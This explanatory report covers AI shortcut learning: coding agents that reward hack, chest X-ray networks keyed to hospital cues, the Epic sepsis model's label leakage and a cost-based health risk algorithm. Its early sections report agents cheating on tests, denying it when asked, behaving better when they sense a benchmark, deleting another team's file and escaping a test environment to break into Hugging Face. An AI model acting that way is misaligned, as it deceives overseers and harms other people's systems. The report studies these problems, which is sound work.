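Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents, with the original cheat present only at the start. Whether the cheat spreads depends on how often agents copy it and how often they solve the task honestly. If a small share x of the accepted programs are cheats, an agent that sees k accepted programs has a chance of about kx of seeing a cheat. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, and agents otherwise solve the task honestly with probability u, the share of cheats among the next accepted programs is about (kθ/u)x.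 The cheat spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a copying probability of 0.1, the share of cheats would grow by a quarter at each step on tasks that agents solve 40% of the time, and shrink by almost half on tasks that they solve 90% of the time. In the experiments, too, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but the cheats persisted in several chains on hard tasks.

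Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect on a larger scale in 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with no teammates' work on view, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

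Rejecting a cheat deterred other agents less than one might expect, as 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of cheats in the delivered work, although reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions. Both results can be true because a reviewer can keep a cheat out of the final product while other agents still read and copy it. To stop the spread, a team would have to remove the rejected work from the shared record.

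### A learned habit or a result of growing ability

Gui calls the searching a "learned shortcut" and "not a sign of intelligence", and says the agents acquired it in training environments that leaked the answer. On this view, the agents on the sealed machine were repeating what had earned rewards in training. Gui inferred this from the agents' behaviour and did not train any of the models or examine their training data.

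Hu and colleagues tested the link to training more directly. As training went on, their models passed the weak grader more often without a matching improvement on the strict one. The training data for many commercial models may have similar faults. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's recent incidents, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the data.

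The rival view is that more capable models cheat more, because they find more loopholes and can carry out longer plans to exploit them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues this, and warns that models may learn to tell which misbehaviour people can detect. Rogero agrees that the methods have become more sophisticated, but finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The test set ImpossibleBench gave the same result except for Claude models, and another test set, SpecBench, gave the opposite result.

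These exceptions suggest that ability limits what a model can do, while training largely determines whether it tries to cheat. Neither Llama 3.3 70B nor GPT-5.5 used the cheats that Hu and colleagues gave them. Llama, the weaker model, may have been unable to recognise or use them, but that explanation is implausible for GPT-5.5, which is highly capable. If ability alone drove cheating, GPT-5.5 should have been among the models that cheated most.

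Ability does affect how much damage an agent can do once it starts looking for an answer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

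### The newest models

In early December 2026, news sites reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. In the table below, the rates for the two GPT and two Gemini 4 models are from Gray Swan's own page, and the others are from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

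| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than copying answers. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results have considerable uncertainty, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models means little. However, the gap between the leading models and those at the bottom is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

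The table mainly compares developers at one point in time, but it shows some signs of improvement, such as the lower figure for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5. OpenAI reports a similar change in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI ran the evaluation itself.

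A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, describes an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Rates can also differ widely between tests. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios but cheated in roughly 30% of runs on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing.

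### Evidence from public bodies

Two public bodies have documented this behaviour in tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. NIST, the US federal standards institute, has also published an account of cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

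Evidence from everyday use is thinner and comes from private groups. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and judged nearly 2% of them to contain severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, and a language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking.

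None of these sources documents a language model looking for the answer instead of solving the task in a public service, and no public body appears to have found a case. This is only weak reassurance, because detecting the behaviour requires someone to read a record of the agent's steps.

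## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital, not the disease

An image classifier returns only a number, without the record of steps that a coding agent leaves, so researchers have to experiment to find out how it reached that number. Several networks that seemed to detect disease in chest X-rays turned out to rely heavily on signs of where and how the image was taken.

The best-known case dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce in places and many research teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and examined what they had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in 2021.

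### Where the images came from

COVID-19 was new, so X-rays of patients with the disease were hard to find. Many teams took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, and DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach in their first dataset. All the positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

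Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore coincided with the diagnosis. A network could score almost perfectly by learning which collection an image came from, without learning anything about lungs. Training the network to ignore an image's source is a common remedy, but it fails here because the network would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

The second set took all its images from the region of Valencia in Spain, which was meant to make it fairer. But its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital and its 1,596 positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

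The researchers trained networks on each set and tested them on both. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here, because a program that always answered "no COVID" would be right on more than 99% of the first set. DeGrave and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Training images | AUROC on held-back images from the same set | AUROC on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and web collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
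| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the other set, the networks' margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing fell by about half, or slightly more. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, says that accuracy fell by half, but only that margin did.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop in performance. One was the size of the network, but simpler models showed the same drop. The other was that X-rays in scientific papers might show clearer signs of disease than those of an average patient with a positive test. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

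### How the researchers identified the cues

The analysis began with saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the markers radiographers place in the picture to show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

Saliency maps can mislead, as the Breakout experiments showed, so the researchers also trained generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they often also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

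The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. When the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of disease rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image. For the positive image, it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. In another test, they moved a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%.

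Swapping or moving 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect as changing the marker or the shoulders, so the network was not simply reacting to an edited picture. The marker and the shoulders therefore influenced the network on those images, but this test does not show how often they decided the answer across all patients.

### Cues that are present in both hospitals

A test at a second hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue is missing there or is linked to the disease differently. The direction of the X-ray beam is one cue that can have a similar link to disease at both hospitals. Radiographers usually X-ray patients from back to front, but they often X-ray very ill patients from front to back with a portable machine.

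In the Valencia set, 58% of the images in the positive collection were front-to-back, compared with 5% in the negative collection. A rule that ignored the lungs and called every front-to-back image positive would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on that set. The networks trained on the first set probably did not learn this rule, because the negative collection in that set had more front-to-back images. But those networks did no better on the Valencia images than the rule would, so an AUROC of 0.76 at a second hospital is weak evidence that a network recognises disease.

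DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and these had an AUROC of about 0.95 or more on outside images. A COVID-19 network could therefore gain from recognising men in both the training images and the outside images, if men made up more of the positive cases in both. The researchers inferred from the drop in scores and the cues that carried over that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure the share directly.

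### Earlier warnings from pneumonia and hip fractures

Researchers had described the problem before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the X-ray department, and the labelling software there also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

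Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of its combined score therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart. It scored 0.815 on the Indiana data, but this figure is uncertain because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

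A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly because of a metal token that staff placed in the corner of the picture. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether a difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals causes a network to use the hospital as a cue. They built training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

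| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it performed on data from other hospitals. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of hospitals, because the researchers varied only the strength of the link between hospital and diagnosis.

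Training and using a network in a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network distinguished emergency department images from ward images at Mount Sinai without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues also warn about chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to detect the drain and then miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated. The sepsis alarm discussed below raises the same problem of relying on what clinicians have already done.

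Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found an even greater dependence on such cues. Of their 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% showed a fracture. From the image alone, networks could identify the scanner model perfectly and predict fairly well whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Their fracture network had an AUROC of 0.78. A model given no image, only data about the care process such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, reached 0.89.

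The researchers then made the fracture network's test harder by comparing patients with fractures to similar patients without them. Matching the patients by age and sex hardly changed the score. Matching them by body mass index, pain and recent falls as well reduced it to 0.67. When the researchers also matched the care process, the score fell to 0.52, no better than guessing, whereas a network that recognised broken bones should have kept most of its score.

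An earlier hip fracture network built by another team scored 0.99 before and after matching. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match for this network, so the test was less strict, but the result suggests that a network can learn to detect fractures without relying on these cues.

### Scanners, sex, age and race

Buying the same scanner for every hospital may not stop a network from telling the hospitals apart. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared four devices of the same model, which use laser pulses and ultrasound, not X-rays, to show blood and oxygen in tissue. Each device had its own pattern of noise, laser energy or sensor wear. After the researchers corrected the visible faults in patient images from two of the devices, a network still told the two apart perfectly. With images at several wavelengths,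 it did almost as well from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres.

Bender and colleagues next trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, and varied how strongly the device predicted the diagnosis in the training data. When the device predicted the diagnosis perfectly, the networks classified patients by device alone. When the two were unrelated, performance stayed stable regardless of the mix of devices in the test data.

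Large pre-trained networks turn an image into a list of numbers that developers can reuse for many medical tasks, so a misleading cue in those numbers could affect every product built on them. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 detection methods to chest X-ray data from several such networks and found signs of the patient's sex, age and race in all of them.

The raw counts overstate the evidence, because three of the 13 methods raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, two to five detected sex, and two to four detected age or race. These methods mainly show that a network's numbers contain information about a patient. To learn whether a diagnosis depends on that information, researchers need an experiment such as the marker swap or the matched hip fracture test.

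Better data collection can remove some cues before training. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports the emphasis on collection. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result covers only the cues the researchers looked for.

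### Which models reached patients

DeGrave, Zech, Badgeley and their colleagues trained their networks for research and tested them on stored images. None of their studies reports that a model harmed a patient.

According to the Allen School, several hospitals installed COVID-Net, one of the published COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues imitated, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability.

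Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is much closer to routine use. Companies sell it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) endorses it as a replacement for human readers in screening, although the WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

### Screening former gold miners

*The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) examines how such software performs on former gold miners in southern Africa. Many have silicosis, lung scarring caused by silica dust. The dust also raises their lifelong risk of tuberculosis, and each disease can hide the other or look like it on an X-ray. The diagnosis affects a miner's treatment and compensation claim.

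In earlier tests on miners, tuberculosis programs had AUROCs above 0.90 when they only had to separate diseased lungs from normal ones, and the best exceeded 0.98. When they had to detect tuberculosis among miners with tuberculosis, silicosis or both, the highest AUROC was 0.81. The second task is harder, so this drop is not evidence of a shortcut. Developers had also trained the programs on populations with little or no silicosis.

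Terespolsky and colleagues obtained about 2,000 miners' X-rays from the South African state agency that assesses compensation claims. They used a public tuberculosis network to map these and international X-rays by how similarly it treats them. The international images separated clearly into those with and without tuberculosis, but the miners' images formed one cluster that mixed the two. The network evidently responded strongly to some difference between the miners' images and the international ones, which could be the equipment, the lung damage or both. The map does not give an error rate.

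The clearest sign of a shortcut came from comparing three networks with accuracies of 80.14%, 80.22% and 95.46%. In the published examples, the least accurate network focused on the wrong lung, the second on the actual site of disease, and the most accurate on a letter "J" in the corner of the picture. However, these X-rays came from the NIH collection because the miners' images lacked the necessary labels, and one example per network is not enough to show how each usually behaves.

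Terespolsky and colleagues do not report how many miners the software misdiagnosed. They describe hundreds of thousands of former miners with little access to screening or social protection, but this harm comes from employment practices and unequal access to medical evaluation rather than a learned shortcut. They argue that public bodies in the region should develop their own software with local images.

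### A trial in routine breast screening

A large Swedish trial shows that imaging AI can work in real care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

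The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers help to show what the screening missed. Unlike a test on held-back old images, this check does not depend on how the training data was assembled.

Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly received a negative result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference may be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

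Gommers and colleagues did not test which image features the software used, so it may still rely on some irrelevant cues. Even if it does, the software and radiologists together found more cancers in this trial. The result may not apply to software working alone, or to countries with different equipment and patients. Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing the method.

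## A sepsis alarm that followed doctors' own suspicions

The Epic Sepsis Model, unlike the COVID-19 networks, was already part of daily care at hundreds of US hospitals when researchers examined it. They found that it looked accurate largely because of predictions it made after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions. The X-ray networks had relied on cues unrelated to disease, such as side markers. An order for antibiotics, by contrast, is a reasonable sign of sepsis, but an alert based on it comes too late to warn the doctor who placed the order.

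### Why hours matter

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, an article from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are more likely to survive, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other conditions. Treating everyone who might have sepsis would give many people antibiotics they do not need.

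Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use to keep patients' notes, test results and orders. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from these records. Epic (2021) said the model detects the first risk factors of infection, "allowing clinicians to enact early treatment measures and save lives".

*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) describes how Epic's sepsis model worked. Epic developed it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. Its inputs included age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication, including orders for common antibiotics. The model multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculated the score every 15 minutes and could alert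 staff when the score reached a threshold, which Epic recommended setting between 5 and 8.

### How an order becomes a prediction

The suspected route has five steps:

1. A doctor sees a feverish, confused patient and suspects a serious infection.
2. The doctor orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, and starts antibiotics.
3. The orders enter the electronic record.
4. At its next calculation, the model takes in the antibiotic order and raises the score, which may trigger an alert.
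5. Later, the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis, and an evaluator counts the alert as a correct early warning.

As an invented example, suppose the score is a percentage risk and an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.5. In this type of model, called logistic regression, adding 1.5 to the sum multiplies the odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The order would raise a patient's score from 2 to about 8 and set off an alert at a threshold of 6, even though the patient's condition had not changed.

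Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain part of the answer. Epic's training labels probably made it more likely. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed for it, and set the onset at the time clinicians intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing is also a doubtful proxy for illness. The health programme in the next section shows this problem more clearly.

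### Missed patients and false alarms

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of 38,455 hospitalisations there. They replaced Epic's billing definition of sepsis with criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63, whereas the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case.

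Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's estimate that the model would still have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a benefit if staff can find those patients among the false alarms, but they make up only 7% of the sepsis cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

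### Cutting off the data when doctors act

Wong's study tested whether the model identified the right patients before they met the criteria for sepsis. It did not establish whether doctors already suspected sepsis in those patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

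The researchers looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. They treated that order as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis, and discarded every prediction made after it. They then took the highest remaining score for each hospitalisation and compared the results with those from later cut-off points.

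| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospitalisations, so an alert before any of these orders was hardly more informative than picking a patient at random. Before the orders, the model had flagged only one in five of the patients who developed sepsis.

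The usual test, which stops when a patient meets the sepsis criteria, is too lenient because at least one of the four orders came before that point in 85% of sepsis cases. An alarm that went off at every such order would have "predicted" all of those cases, more than twice the 38% that the Epic model predicted, without giving doctors any new information.

### What the fall in accuracy proves

The scores might also have fallen because the model had less information early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided patients into five groups by how much data was available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the data increased.

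They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. This larger fall is consistent with the Epic model relying on orders. But the comparison model's AUROC also fell, and it didn't use orders, so much of the Epic model's fall may reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early.

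Antibiotic orders were an input to the model, but how far they drove its scores is an inference from its results, and Kamran and colleagues present it as one. Their co-author Jenna Wiens introduces the explanation with "We suspect" in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. A direct test would remove only the antibiotic order from a patient's record and recalculate the score, similar to the marker swap in the X-ray study. Hospitals may have been able to run this test, since Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the full formula and inputs were available to administrators.

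Results from five hospitals in North Carolina support the concern about timing. Because antibiotic orders inflate the model's score, Schertz and colleagues assessed it at a point 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. With a threshold of 8, the model had flagged only 19.7% of 1,324 sepsis cases by then. Its flags typically came 68 minutes after that point, or 53 minutes after the doctor's order. An old checklist based on temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells had flagged 43.3% of the cases by the same point, but it also flagged 58% of patients without sepsis, compared with the model's 27%.

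None of these studies counted patients whom the alarm harmed. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could tire staff, lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw attention away from patients the model had missed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. That was early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients had changed and hospitals were short of resources, so label leakage may not have caused the excess alerts.

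### A trial in which the alarm helped

After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had found that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 40-minute figure closely matches the result of a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland.

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on 598 emergency patients whose scores triggered the alarm. For 285 of them, the alert appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist. For the other 313, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. Patients whose alerts were shown typically received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the next four weeks, they also had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of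 hospital, compared with 22.5.

The evidence for shorter stays is weaker than news reports suggested. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk for the Ohio Hospital Association, Tarabichi (2021) reported a median stay of 3.2 days with the alert and 4.0 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in deaths within 28 days, 6.0% with the alert and 9.9% without, could also be due to chance.

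The findings of the trial and the Michigan studies can both be correct. As Tarabichi explained in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, a validation study measures how well the model performs, whereas the trial tested whether a physician does better with it. An alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug sooner. In the trial, the time between ordering an antibiotic and giving it fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. Because the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist's involvement together, it cannot show how much the model contributed.

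Some of the benefit may still have come from early warning. When MetroHealth first ran the model silently, the alert came before antibiotics in 53.6% of cases. But The Hospitalist (2022) reported that a smaller study of more than 200 patients in another emergency department found little difference in time to antibiotics.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* says the company had adopted Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients.

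Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They say that the first version's likely faults included using antibiotics as an input, and that the second version addressed earlier concerns about method. They do not say that Epic removed the antibiotic inputs.

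The results suggest that the new version depends much less on doctors' orders. Its AUROC across the four health systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 before any order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same patients, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the criteria, and it also did worse than the new version before any such order. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system.

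Doctors' judgement still affects the labels. The study's version of Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version of the model was introduced and the hospitals had already been using the old one.

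False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* how much the model's measured performance depends on the evaluation method. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area while the new version ran silently, so its alerts could not influence doctors. They first used one score per hospitalisation, taking the highest in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what staff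 experience. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues did not adjust the model to local patients, but all four systems in the larger study did, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives. Epic reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

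## A health programme that measured need by cost

Epic's first sepsis model learned partly from hospital bills. Another kind of health software learned to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems used the prediction to decide who needed extra care. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

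### The programme and its score

The software selects patients for "high-risk care management". Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that these programmes give chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra primary care visits to try to prevent serious complications. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who would gain most. Nobody can observe that gain directly, because it is the difference between how a patient does with the programme and how they would have done without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most, and use software to predict need.

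No database records a patient's health needs. The model's maker, which the study does not name, chose a label that insurers do record, the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The model predicts that spending from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs. It does not use race.

Cost was an understandable choice because sicker people generally need and receive more care. Obermeyer told Scientific American that spending sums up a person's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used models of this type by how well they predicted cost.

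At the hospital in the study, the software gave each patient a new risk score every year. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it showed information from the records to the patient's primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

### Two equally ill patients

In this invented example, five patients are competing for two places. Anna and Ben have the same five chronic conditions. Anna lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly. Ben works shifts, has no car and misses most of his appointments, so insurers spend much less on him. The model predicts exactly what each patient will cost in the coming year.

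| Patient | Access to care | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Good | 5 | $15,500 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Carl | Good | 4 | $12,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Dora | Good | 3 | $9,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | Poor | 5 | $8,500 | 4 | Joint 1 |
| Eve | Good | 2 | $5,000 | 5 | 5 |

The places go to Anna and Carl. Ben ranks behind two healthier patients and would miss out even if the hospital added a third place. Comparing the predictions with the next year's bills would reveal no error, because Ben's care does cost only $8,500. It costs so little because he still cannot get to the clinic. A more accurate algorithm would not help him, since it would predict the same bill.

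### Equal costs and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had information that outside researchers seldom get: the model's inputs, its label, its scores and the patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. If R is the risk score, C is cost and H is the amount of illness, a score that treats the two groups alike on both measures satisfies

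E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White] and E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E is the average among patients with that score. The first equation roughly held and the second did not.

| Patients compared | Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

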